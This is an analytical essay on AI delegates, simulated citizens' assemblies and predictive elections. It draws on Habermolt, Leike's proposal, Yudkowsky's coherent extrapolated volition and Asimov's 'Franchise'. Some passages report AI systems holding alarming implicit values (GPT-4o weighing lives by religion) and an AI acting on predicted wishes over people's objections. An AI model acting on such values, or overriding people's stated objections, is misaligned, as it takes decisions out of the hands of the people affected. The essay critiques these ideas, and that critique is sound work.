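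The developers also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, across ten discussions. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on each statement. Habermolt's statements averaged only 2.2 and 1.5, while those from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. According to *Habermolt*, agents didn't recognise these specific statements as their own, but the two judges disagreed with each other on this. Asked to choose for each agent between the specific statement and a plain summary of the discussion, OpenAI's judge favoured the specific one in 26% of the clear verdicts and Anthropic's in 87%. These verdicts are a model's guess about what would suit an agent, and the agent's views are themselves a guess about its user's.

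### A winner that most delegates never considered

The Schulze method needs complete rankings, but new statements can arrive after a delegate has ranked the existing ones. Habermolt places each new statement in the middle of each delegate's ranking until that delegate's next review. The developers call this an unbiased starting position, but it can decide the result.

Suppose the delegates submitted the residents' rankings from the last section. Dev's and Ella's delegates rank A first, Farid's and Grace's rank B first, and Hugh's ranks C first. Hugh's delegate then writes a new statement, D, and ranks it first. The other four lists don't rank D, so it enters each at the middle rank, which is second in a list of three. D then beats A and B by three votes to two each, and C by five to none. It becomes the group's consensus although none of the residents and only one of the five delegates have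 considered it.

D would probably lose in a longer list with a clear favourite. The delegates can also move D up or down later, but the platform's data contain only one ranking per delegate per discussion, which suggests they seldom do.

### From discussion to legislation

A wrong consensus on Habermolt only changes a web page, but other proposals would have delegates vote on policies or laws. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo presented the idea of "augmented democracy", in which software agents would help citizens take part in many more decisions than they could manage alone. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy can't vote for both. With an agent to read the proposals, she could support each policy separately.

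Hidalgo tested part of this idea with Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and Umberto Grandi in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

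*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis that reprints the study, reports that the best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70.4%. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a rule that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They were also right between 65% and 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, a case where the rule makes no prediction.

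The rule is a weak baseline, though, because the models had learned from other volunteers' choices among the same proposals and could score well partly by favouring proposals that were popular with everyone. They also had no access to anything the person had said. A model that votes on Grace's behalf because she is a left-wing graduate of a certain age is closer to a silicon sample than to a delegate. Even the best model would get about 23 of every 100 choices wrong.

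Some people would also get better delegates than others. All six models predicted left-wing volunteers more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than non-graduates. In some cases a model gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

The models were more useful for estimating totals. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267 volunteers. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. The volunteers don't represent Brazil, however, and the researchers concluded that language models weren't ready for a full system of augmented democracy. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model given a long interview with each person might do much better.

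### The AI mayor of Tama

In surveys, some people favour giving AI political power. Gudiño-Rosero mentions a 2019 report in which 25% of 2,576 people in eight European countries favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60% of the sample would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%.

AI candidates have done less well in elections. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let "artificial intelligence determine policies by gathering city data," as quoted in SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts* (2018). The campaign won 4,013 votes, by Gudiño-Rosero's account, but an AI mayor candidate in 2022 won only 516. Turnout doesn't explain the fall, since the number of voters rose from 44,788 to 52,421, according to Tama City's *多摩市長選挙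 投票状況* (2022). The AI mayor's share of the vote dropped from about 9% to 1%.

Votes for a fringe candidate in one city are weak evidence of what people would think of having their own delegates. Hidalgo and his colleagues also stress that they want many agents, each controlled by its own citizen, rather than one AI that listens to everyone. But the AI mayor had one advantage over most of the systems in this report, because its supporters asked the residents of Tama for permission and the residents were able to refuse, which they did.

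### One person, one bot

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) describes a system in which every citizen would have an AI agent that reflected her political views, ethical intuitions and preferences about public spending. The agent would read every legislative proposal and vote on it according to her preferences. She would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in to vote herself whenever she liked.

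Lavi argues that direct democracy is a good ideal that large societies gave up for practical reasons. Nobody has time to read every bill, so people vote every few years for representatives who reflect their views badly. An AI agent could read the bills for them. She compares the agent to a lawyer, who works for you and knows things you don't, and says it shouldn't be a digital clone. She sets aside problems such as bias and invented facts, which somebody would have to solve before her proposal could work.

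She takes other worries more seriously. The public can be wrong or cruel, so she wants basic principles to be harder to change than ordinary laws, as they already are under constitutions. Someone could manipulate millions of agents at once through the news they read. Leaders would have to build the system and then give up their power to it, which she finds so unlikely that she calls the proposal almost paradoxical. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager. If nobody develops the model, nobody will ever use it, and she thinks the present course is bad enough to justify betting on a small chance.

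Her reply on privacy is less convincing. She says that armies and banks protect their systems, that people now broadcast their politics online, and that citizens will have less to fear from the state once power is widely spread. But a secret ballot also protects voters from employers, husbands and anyone who wants to buy a vote. If Grace can check how her agent voted, she can probably show the record to other people, who can then demand to see it. It will therefore be difficult to design a system that lets her inspect her agent's votes properly and also keeps them strictly secret.

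### What an appointment covers

Even so, someone who appoints a delegate, instructs it, inspects its work and can dismiss it has actually consented to something. The volunteers at the food charity did this when they chose the models that would vote for them. By contrast, in another part of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, the researchers built agents from the speeches and votes of Swiss members of parliament and had agents from the same party deliberate. The resulting statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. However good these agents are, they don't speak for the members, because the members never appointed them.

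It is harder to say which votes an appointment authorises. Suppose Grace tells her delegate to support anything that puts on more weekend buses. When the council votes on an extra Sunday service, the delegate only has to recognise that her instruction applies, and she has authorised the vote even if she never hears of it. If the council then proposes to pay for the buses by closing the library, which she has said she loves, the delegate must predict which she would give up. In a national vote on assisted dying, a subject she has never mentioned, the delegate guesses from her age, her education and her views on buses.

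If a person tells her AI delegate to guess how she would vote, she has authorized it to vote on that guess, even on a question she has never considered. But her permission doesn't make a vote on assisted dying evidence of what she thinks about it, because the vote reflects her views only if the guess is accurate. A government that used such votes to announce that "54% of citizens support assisted dying" would be confusing permission to vote for people with evidence of their views.

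Under Habermolt's rules, delegates should stay out of discussions they know too little about. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the delegate to judge the limits of its own authority. A lawyer unsure whether her client would accept a settlement would ask the client. She also has professional duties and can lose her licence. Jarrett and colleagues point out that they trained their delegates only to imitate people, not to be factual or transparent.

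A defender of delegates can answer that Grace doesn't see most of her member of parliament's votes either, and may have voted for someone else. A delegate that is right three times out of four could well represent her better, which is a strong argument against holding delegates to a standard that no politician meets. But hardly anyone except Grace has a reason to check her delegate. A politician's votes are public, and journalists and rivals have good reasons to look for the bad ones, so Grace may hear about them without checking.

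Her appointment also covers only her own vote. If the delegates of 60% of the town approve the Sunday rule, the rule binds Hugh too, even if he never wanted a delegate. The town would first have to decide, through a process open to Hugh, that delegates' votes count.

### Silence after a notice

On Habermolt, 91 people had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by the platform, and only 8 had ever revised one. This would suggest that most owners approve of what their delegates do, but only if silence means approval.

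When the chair of a small meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, their silence fairly counts as approval, because everyone heard the question, knew how the chair would take it if they stayed silent, and could have objected by raising a hand. Habermolt's weekly email meets these conditions poorly. It features a single action, although the average agent had written about 15 opinions, and users who open it may not realise that anyone will treat their silence as agreement.

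A language model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user, which is a reasonable use of a little attention. But it does this by comparing each action with the delegate's stored memory. If the delegate misunderstood the user in the interview, an opinion based on that misunderstanding will match the memory perfectly, and the model will probably pick a different action for the email.

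The developers read the figure as a problem rather than a sign that users are satisfied. They suggest asking for corrections while people are already on the site and sending more urgent notices when the risk of a mistake is high. They also admit that a correction mostly helps in future, because it changes the delegate's memory but not the opinions it has already submitted on similar questions. The user has to find and fix each of those, which takes more work the more active the delegate has been. The platform also cannot distinguish a user correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind.

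The platform could find out what silence means by asking a random sample of the users who didn't respond. Suppose it shows 50 of them an opinion that their own delegate wrote and requires each to answer yes or no. If 15 say no, then roughly 30% of such opinions are wrong, give or take about 13 points. If few say no, that would be a reason to trust the delegates more, but the other users' silence still wouldn't count as approval, because users who never opened the email haven't given an answer.

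On a small matter such as bus shelters, Grace could reasonably tell her delegate to vote unless she objects, because she set the rule herself and little depends on any one vote. A designer could have the delegate abstain on more serious questions, such as a law on assisted dying, until its owner says yes.

A person also needs to be able to dismiss her AI delegate. On Habermolt she can withdraw an opinion at any time and the platform recalculates the result, but a parliament can't repeal a law each time somebody withdraws a vote. Binding votes need a deadline, after which dismissing the delegate can affect only later votes. The deadline is useful to her only if she hears about the vote beforehand.

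Dismissing a delegate can also reduce a person's influence. If the delegates vote on 2,000 proposals a year and Grace dismisses hers, she can study perhaps twenty proposals herself, while her neighbours' delegates go on voting on all 2,000. She might keep a delegate she distrusts because a bad one seems better than none. For her consent to reflect more than a lack of alternatives, the system would have to offer her another option, such as an elected representative who casts the votes of everyone without a delegate.

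## Simulated citizens' assemblies as a source of values for AI

An AI delegate speaks for one person, who can at least try to check what it says. Some researchers would use simulated people to decide which values an AI system should follow with everyone. A chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks for a racist joke or its opinion on abortion, and sensible people who know the same facts disagree about what it should say. Currently, the company that makes the chatbot mostly decides. A simulated public could decide instead, but the people it simulates might never hear about it.

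### What humanity would want if it knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal to give an AI much more powerful than any human. He distrusted plans to write down a few great moral principles, because whoever wrote them would probably leave something out, and the AI might then keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He wanted the answer to come from humanity, but not by asking people what they currently think.

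His main example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. If you know this, handing him box A doesn't help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would model every living person's mind in as much detail as it needed. It would estimate what each person would think after learning new facts, or after growing up for fifty more years among others who were also changing, and look for wishes common to these billions of estimates.

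One reason not to rely on present opinion is that people get facts wrong, as Fred did. Another is that moral views change, and Yudkowsky thinks they have greatly improved. Racial segregation on American buses was within living memory when he wrote, and he suspects that some practice we find normal will look just as bad to our descendants. People can also misunderstand themselves. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but Fred actually hates Steve and believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. An AI that carried out Fred's decision would ignore that moral belief.

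The further an AI extrapolates, the less the result resembles anything Fred would say today, a gap Yudkowsky calls "distance." Box B is a short distance away, because Fred would accept it as soon as somebody opened the box. At a long distance, Fred wouldn't understand what his improved self wanted. The AI should therefore be much more willing to use a distant prediction to prevent something than to impose something. It would also consider how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the essay, and left them as something humanity's volition could adopt later.

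Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, this sort of prediction should go no further than what the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, because obeying a foolish wish could kill the person who made the wish. That danger is a good reason to refuse some wishes but a weaker reason to act on a prediction the person rejects, since the AI could often do nothing and explain why.

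Under the plan, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down if humanity's extrapolated volition rejected the whole arrangement. But this rejection is also a prediction, so the AI would rely on a prediction to decide whether people object to its use of predictions.

Real people have some control before the AI starts. The programmers can switch it off, and they might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. This is a kind of ratification, but by one person on behalf of billions. Yudkowsky writes that the resulting system "has no moral authority", and he expects people to vote directly once they have become wise enough.

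### Recording real mini-publics

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) starts from people who exist, rather than from the people we would be after another fifty years, whom nobody can interview. Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, describes his plan as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's goal, with language models as the means.

Developers would first collect questions on which a chatbot's answer depends on values. They would then pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions in mini-publics, with AI assistants to look up facts, and would record the discussions and decisions. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views. Leike prefers these statements to a list of demographic facts, because people of the same age, sex and income often disagree.

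Next, the developers would fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's description. To answer a new question, they would run many copies of the model, each with a different description, let the copies discuss the question, and combine their conclusions.

Leike's main reason for simulating deliberation is cost. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while training a chatbot can involve millions of small judgements about values. A real public could write the general principles but couldn't apply them to every training example. He estimated that a dollar spent on the cheap OpenAI model available in early 2023 could simulate tens of hours of deliberation.

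He imagines a button in ChatGPT that lets a user object to a response and starts a simulated mini-public on whether the response was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join it. If the simulated citizens disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to a human reviewer and then into the chatbot's training. In this example the prediction would advise the reviewer, but the same system could also give provisional answers within minutes when circumstances change.

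Leike insists that people should always take part in important decisions, and that the simulation is a cheap approximation of democratic institutions, not a replacement. He wants developers to keep checking some of its results against real people, so the simulated participants should have the backgrounds of real people who could take part in a check. The people the model imitates would rate how well it represents them, and the most informative test would compare the model's decisions with those of real mini-publics. Developers would publish the discussions unless they involved private information. They would also vary the mix of simulated participants to see whether the answer changed.

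Some of the advantages Leike lists would make the simulation less faithful. Developers could make the simulated participants more willing to compromise with people they would normally avoid. This might produce better agreements, but Leike acknowledges that the simulated participants would then be nicer than real people. He also sees no easy way to make them smarter without changing their values, since education tends to change people's values too.

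He is more cautious than Yudkowsky about moral progress. His system would represent what people value now. If their values changed, developers would have to record new discussions, so the AI would improve morally only as fast as people did. This is slower than Yudkowsky's approach, but it relies on people actually changing their minds.

Leike acknowledges several drawbacks. Most people would not take part, and would have to trust a technology they don't understand. If a decision went wrong, there would be nobody to blame, because no person had made it. The few people whose discussions developers recorded would have far more influence than anyone else. And a democratic process can still give silly results, like the online poll that picked Boaty McBoatface as the name of a British research ship.

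### When to simulate and when to ask

If important questions need real people and minor ones don't, an AI developer has to tell them apart. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) offers a way to think about this. Its ideal is the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach in a fair negotiation with unlimited time and information. An AI usually can't find that agreement, so it should get as close as its resources allow.

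It could bring the people together, as a citizens' assembly does, or simulate their negotiation, using either detailed models of each person or rough assumptions about them. It could also apply a rule or precedent from an earlier negotiation, which is the quickest and least accurate option.

To compare possible arrangements, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying the gains that each of the N people affected would get from arrangement x, compared with having no agreement:

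mutual benefit of x = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Suppose closing the town centre every Sunday would be worth 9 to Grace and 1 to Hugh, and a trial with exemptions for deliveries would be worth 5 to Grace and 4 to Hugh. The closure has the higher total (10 against 9), but the trial has the higher product (20 against 9). Multiplying the values favours options that benefit everyone, and a closure that left Hugh no better off would score 0.

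The AI then picks the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the cost of using it. If a fixed rule would produce a benefit of 12 at a cost of 1, a simulated negotiation 18 at a cost of 3, and a real meeting 20 at a cost of 15, the AI should simulate the negotiation. In an unfamiliar dispute, where the rule and the simulation would both probably go wrong, the meeting could be the best choice.

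This makes sense as a way to save effort, but it treats asking people as just a laborious way to get information. If Hugh resents not being asked, the AI can count his resentment as a reduction in the gain and trade it off against everything else. The formula has no separate term for his right to be asked. Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that people freely opt in to, and nobody opts in to a simulated one. They do say that real negotiation is especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement, but they leave open exactly when an AI should go back to people and what it should ask them.

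Some scholars of deliberative democracy would use simulated discussions only to improve real ones. A trainee facilitator, for instance, could practise on simulated parents and teachers arguing about mental health care in schools, interrupt whenever she thought one was dominating, and then try again with the same group. If the simulation was unrealistic, she would learn bad habits, but no school would have to adopt the simulated parents' policy.

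### The simulated assembly in *Utility Engineering*

At least one team has trained a model on a simulated assembly's votes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the larger models' choices were fairly consistent, as if each outcome had a definite value. Some of these values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. The researchers wanted to replace preferences like this with those of a citizens' assembly, because assemblies are designed to reach balanced and informed conclusions, and they simulated the assembly instead of convening one.

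For each question, they drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then made each person a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal odds. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta, played the six citizens, and each chose one of two outcomes. The study's outcomes range from a national carbon tax or a 10% fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak. The result for each question was a vote share:

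p = votes for outcome A / 6

The full set had 12,746 questions about pairs of 373 outcomes, which makes about 76,000 simulated votes.

The researchers used these shares to fine-tune a smaller model from the same family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training reduced a penalty that depends on the probabilities, P(A) and P(B), that the model gives to each answer:

penalty = −p × log P(A) − (1 − p) × log P(B)

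If four of the six citizens chose A, p is 0.67. A model that gives A a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.84, while one that gives it 67% gets 0.64, the lowest possible. So the model learns how divided the citizens were as well as which side won. A second penalty discouraged changes in how the model processes ordinary text, to protect its other abilities.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the model on 2,550 questions held out from training. It agreed with the simulated majority on 73.2% of them before training and 90.6% afterwards. A measure of how far the model acts on its preferences fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, though they describe it as mostly preserved. The model's political bias also visibly decreased, which they take as evidence that the effect extends beyond the training questions.

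These results show that the training worked. The 90.6% measures how well a small Llama model learned to agree with citizens simulated by a larger one. The account of the experiment reports no comparison between the simulated votes and real people's votes, so the results don't show that the values were those of Americans.

The word "assembly" also overstates what took place. The simulated citizens heard no evidence and never spoke to each other, so the procedure was closer to a silicon sample with six respondents per question. A sample that small is noisy. If 60% of the simulated population prefers A, six random members will show a majority for B about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time. Much of this noise probably averages out in training, since each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average, but errors shared by all the simulated citizens would remain.

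The researchers' choices also influenced the votes. They made each simulated citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, so a rancher in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a young teacher in San Francisco was, and nobody was an independent. They also told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. These instructions may have corrected a bias in how the model plays the two parties, or they may have moved the centre of the assembly to the right, and nobody can tell which without real votes for comparison. The decrease in political bias therefore partly reflects where the researchers put the centre.

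The wording of the study's outcomes also creates a problem, because "you" changes meaning when the preferences are used for training. One example outcome is "You receive $500,000." A simulated citizen who prefers this is answering as most people would. But when the researchers train a model on that preference, "you" refers to the model, which learns to prefer getting the money itself. Citizens might want many things for themselves that they wouldn't want an AI to want. To find out which values people would give an AI, researchers would have to put questions about the AI on the ballot.

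### The model's own opinions

The circularity objection is that the leanings of the model that simulates the citizens affect their votes, which then define the values a model should have. Suppose a company worries that its model is biased, asks the model to simulate a fair public, and trains it on the result. The trained model could keep the bias, which would now appear to have democratic approval. *Utility Engineering* used two models, but both are Llama models and were probably trained on much of the same text.

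A defender can say that a model can describe opinions it doesn't share, much as a novelist can write a convincing villain. The results of Mazeika and colleagues give this some support. The untrained model disagreed with the simulated majority on more than a quarter of the questions, so the votes didn't simply repeat its own preferences. With six voters per question, though, chance must explain some of the difference.

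Chen and colleagues' formula for AI delegates mixes a person's view with the model's prior, and adapting it shows what is right about this defence. Suppose a model believes that 70% of citizens support a carbon tax, while its own leaning corresponds to 90%. If the simulated vote falls halfway between the two, the first assembly will show 80% support. If developers then train the model on each result before holding the next assembly, support will fall to 75%, then 72.5%, and so on towards 70%, as the influence of the model's original leaning gradually disappears.

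But suppose that only 60% of real citizens support the tax. The simulated vote will still settle at 70%, however many assemblies the developers hold. By then the model will agree with its simulated assembly almost perfectly, so it will pass a test like the one in *Utility Engineering*. Repeating the simulation can remove the effect of the model's own opinions about the tax, but it won't correct the model's mistakes about what citizens think, which can be large, as Pew's digital twins showed.

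### Anchoring the simulation in human data

The best reply to the objection is to keep supplying the model with new evidence about real people. In Leike's proposal, the model learns from recorded human discussions, and developers then compare its decisions with those of real mini-publics. The simulated citizens could still be wrong, but this comparison would reveal their errors. The proposal is much stronger than the *Utility Engineering* experiment in this respect, though it is only a proposal.

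Comparing the simulation with twenty real mini-publics on randomly chosen questions would cost $6 million, at $300,000 each. If the simulation matched eighteen of them, its true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Twenty comparisons would be enough to detect a very bad simulation, or one that always errs in the same direction, but not to show that it was right about a question unlike any of the twenty.

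Real mini-publics don't always agree with each other. The separate groups in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly showed signs of moving together on only some of their questions. So a simulation that sometimes differs from a real mini-public may be no worse than a second real one. To find out, developers would have to give some questions to two human groups and judge the simulation against the level of agreement between them.

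Suitable data already exist for some policy questions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx use changes of opinion in four Deliberative Polls to judge how language models influence people. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six models. The study didn't test simulated citizens, but a developer could use similar data to check whether simulated participants change their minds in the same direction as the real ones did. The developer would have to make sure the model hadn't been trained on the results.

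### Asking a thousand people

Developers can also collect principles from real people. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about a thousand Americans contributed principles for a language model's "constitution", a written list of rules for its behaviour. In the usual version of this method, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the constitution, and developers train it on the revised answers.

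The model built with public input showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, and being helpful without being harmful. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the baseline might refuse to answer. The bias scores don't show whether the public would have liked the reframed answers.

This approach also relies on prediction. A person may contribute the principle that an AI should be fair, but a model then determines what fairness requires in thousands of particular answers. Unlike in *Utility Engineering*, though, the principles came from people who could raise ideas the developers hadn't thought of. A simulated citizen choosing between given options, such as a kayak and a carbon tax, couldn't raise a different question, such as who owns the AI.

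### Who approved the procedure

Contributing a principle to a constitution doesn't amount to ratifying the finished document, and a thousand Americans can't ratify it for everyone who uses the model.

In the simulated cases, the designers also decide who counts as the public, what to ask and how to count the votes. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive and let them decide whether to extend the vote to chimpanzees. Mazeika and colleagues chose Americans, split evenly between two parties. A forum proposal, *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, has language models argue on behalf of groups such as liberals and environmentalists. Whoever writes the models' instructions specifies what each group values, and so decides much of what the debate will contain.

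The voting rule can matter just as much, and even a perfect simulation of the citizens doesn't determine which rule to use. Leike considers quadratic voting, in which voters have a budget of credits and pay the square of the number of votes they cast, so two votes on a question cost four credits. Suppose 60 simulated citizens mildly want a chatbot to answer a question about abortion bluntly and cast one vote each, while 40 feel strongly that it should decline and cast two votes each. The blunt answer wins 60 to 40 under simple majority rule, but declining wins 80 to 60 under quadratic voting.

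A defender could fairly say that real assemblies have the same problem. Somebody decided who could vote in the first election, and no vote could have authorised that decision. Yudkowsky accepts this about his own plan, saying that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". But members of a real assembly can complain about the agenda, and voters can replace the politicians who set it. Simulated citizens can produce a complaint if the designers allow for one, but they cannot make anyone respond.

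The designers could ask a parliament or a real citizens' assembly to review the procedure itself. That body could examine the choice of population, the questions, the voting rule and the results of the checks, and either approve the system for a fixed period or reject it. If the system were approved, the simulation could handle the millions of small questions that nobody has time for. This would resemble a patient giving advance permission for a preference predictor. The vote would be ratification only if a rejection forced the developer to stop using the system. If only American institutions voted, people in Kenya or Japan who use the same chatbot would still have no say.

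## If the prediction were perfect: Asimov's electronic election

A better model would remove many of the objections to simulated assemblies, silicon samples and AI delegates. In Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955), a computer predicts well enough to run a country's elections. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) summarises the story, which is set in November 2008. The computer, Multivac, takes in most of the information about economic and political conditions and estimates which candidate will win. It can't measure a few social influences, so it picks one citizen and questions him about the mood of the country.

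The citizen is Norman Muller, a clerk from Indiana. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* recounts how a secret service agent explains that Multivac doesn't look for the smartest or strongest person, "just the most representative American". Norman answers questions for three hours and later remembers only one, about the price of eggs, which he didn't know. Nobody asks him to choose a candidate. Multivac combines his answers with its other data to decide the election, and Norman is proud that the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise" through him.

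Two correct election predictions inspired the story, according to Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. The pollster George Gallup predicted Roosevelt's victory in 1936, and the computer UNIVAC I predicted Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. According to the blog TeachPrivacy, "Franchise" shows how ridiculous blind faith in technology is. Vallor (2017), in *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac*, thinks it evokes a technocrat's dream, or a dystopia.

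But suppose Multivac could predict every citizen's vote without error, and didn't even need Norman to do it. Would the country lose anything by giving up elections?

### The case for Multivac

Many eligible people don't vote in real elections. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a local vote in the Swiss city of Aarau in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people took part, or about 12%. Low turnout can change the result if one side votes at a higher rate than the other. Suppose 540 of 1,000 residents support the ministry's Sunday rule and 460 oppose it. If only 45% of the supporters vote, because many have to work that day, and 60% of the opponents vote, the rule loses by 276 votes to 243. Multivac would count all 1,000 residents, and the rule would pass.

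*Fair Voting Methods* tried a crude version of this, using more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted in 363 scenarios from national elections and from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. AI representation worked better for abstainers than for voters in general.

Voters also make mistakes. Some misread the ballot, and others vote because of a false rumour about what a candidate has promised. A perfect predictor would identify how the first group meant to vote and how the second would have voted had they known the truth. Vallor calls the process that Multivac replaces messy, partisan, costly and all too corruptible. If citizens don't cast votes, nobody can buy their votes or frighten them away from the polling station.

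Even critics of such systems see the appeal. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, consider AI agents that faithfully represent individual voters. They write that if a fair rule combined the agents' judgements, the result could have some of the virtues of participatory democracy while requiring no more effort from citizens than representative democracy does, and perhaps less. Revel and Pénigaud ask, as a challenge to their own view, why a more accurate instrument shouldn't replace majority voting, which measures what people want imperfectly and gives results that depend on the voting procedure.

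### Which election would it predict?

Revel and Pénigaud reply that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, so a more accurate instrument would have nothing to measure. Rousseau's "general will" was supposed to be both the result of a majority vote under the right conditions and the decision each citizen would reach after due reflection. Revel and Pénigaud think that long experience of deep and lasting disagreement has made this hard to believe.

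They illustrate the problem with seven voters and three options. Here are their rankings, with options from the Sunday dispute:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | permanent closure | trial | no closure |
| 2 | trial | no closure | permanent closure |
| 1 | no closure | trial | permanent closure |

If the town counts first choices, permanent closure wins with four of seven votes. If it uses a Borda count, the trial wins with 9 points, against 8 for permanent closure and 4 for no closure. Even if Multivac predicted all seven rankings perfectly, the rankings alone would not determine which option "the town" wants.

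The rankings themselves can also depend on how people express them. A secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, may give a different result from a public vote, which makes them answer to their neighbours. Revel and Pénigaud see no reason to call one result the real will of the people and the other a distortion.

A defender of Multivac can accept all this and reply that the law already specifies a secret ballot, a date and a way of counting, so Multivac only has to predict the result of that election. This is a good reply, but it removes most of the reason for using the machine. An exact forecast of the Sunday referendum would reproduce the unequal turnout, the rumours and the misread ballot papers, so it would show the rule losing by 276 votes to 243, and the town would save little except the cost of the polling stations.

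To do better than the real election, Multivac has to predict a different one, in which everybody votes and knows the facts. Somebody must then decide which facts to include and what to do about people who choose not to vote. *Fair Voting Methods* points out that abstainers often have legitimate reasons and that abstaining can send a powerful message. If a woman refuses to vote because she thinks all the candidates are corrupt, adding her predicted vote for the least corrupt one hides her protest. *Generative AI voting* (2024), another study of AI representatives in elections, says it doesn't advocate using AI to replace people who choose to abstain.

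The indeterminacy argument allows for a perfect forecast, but it shows that somebody has to choose what to forecast, and that this choice can change the winner however good the machine is.

### Seeing the count

Revel and Pénigaud also object that citizens couldn't see how the machine had counted them. They hold that legitimacy depends on informed consent, so the rules for transferring power must be clear to everyone, and everyone must be able to see that they are clear to everyone else. A paper-ballot election comes close to this. Hugh knows that his cross counts as one vote and that Grace's does too. A language model processes people's words in ways that hardly anyone can interpret, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that people can consent to a procedure they don't understand.

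Researchers may eventually learn to explain what happens inside such models, so part of this objection concerns present technology. But a perfectly accurate machine could still be secret. TeachPrivacy compares "Franchise" with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a court had used a computer program's prediction that a man was likely to commit more crimes when sentencing him. He argued that he should be able to see how the program had reached this prediction, an objection that would apply even if the prediction were correct. The company that made the program claimed a trade secret, and the state's Supreme Court rejected his argument.

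A defender of Multivac could redesign it to print a predicted ballot for every citizen. Anyone could then add up the ballots, and Hugh could check that his was counted once. He still wouldn't know how the machine got from the facts of his life to his ballot, but he could say whether the ballot was right. Letting him check it would therefore be close to asking him how he votes. If the government also let him change it, as Habermolt's users can change what their delegates have written, he would have a vote again, with a suggestion already filled in. Otherwise, he would only learn what the government had decided on his behalf.

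### Control, blame and losing

The political philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Revel and Pénigaud quote, says a democratic state needs a system of collective control in which individuals share equally. Revel and Pénigaud argue that nobody could verify that an AI system had treated everyone's input equally. This is a serious problem today, because an election run on the models that Gudiño-Rosero tested in Brazil would have represented some citizens more accurately than others. Multivac is assumed to represent everyone equally accurately.

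It's less clear whether Multivac's citizens have any control to share. A defender of Multivac will say they do, because if Grace preferred the other candidate, the machine would detect this and the total would change by one, as in an election. The result depends on her preferences as much as on Hugh's.

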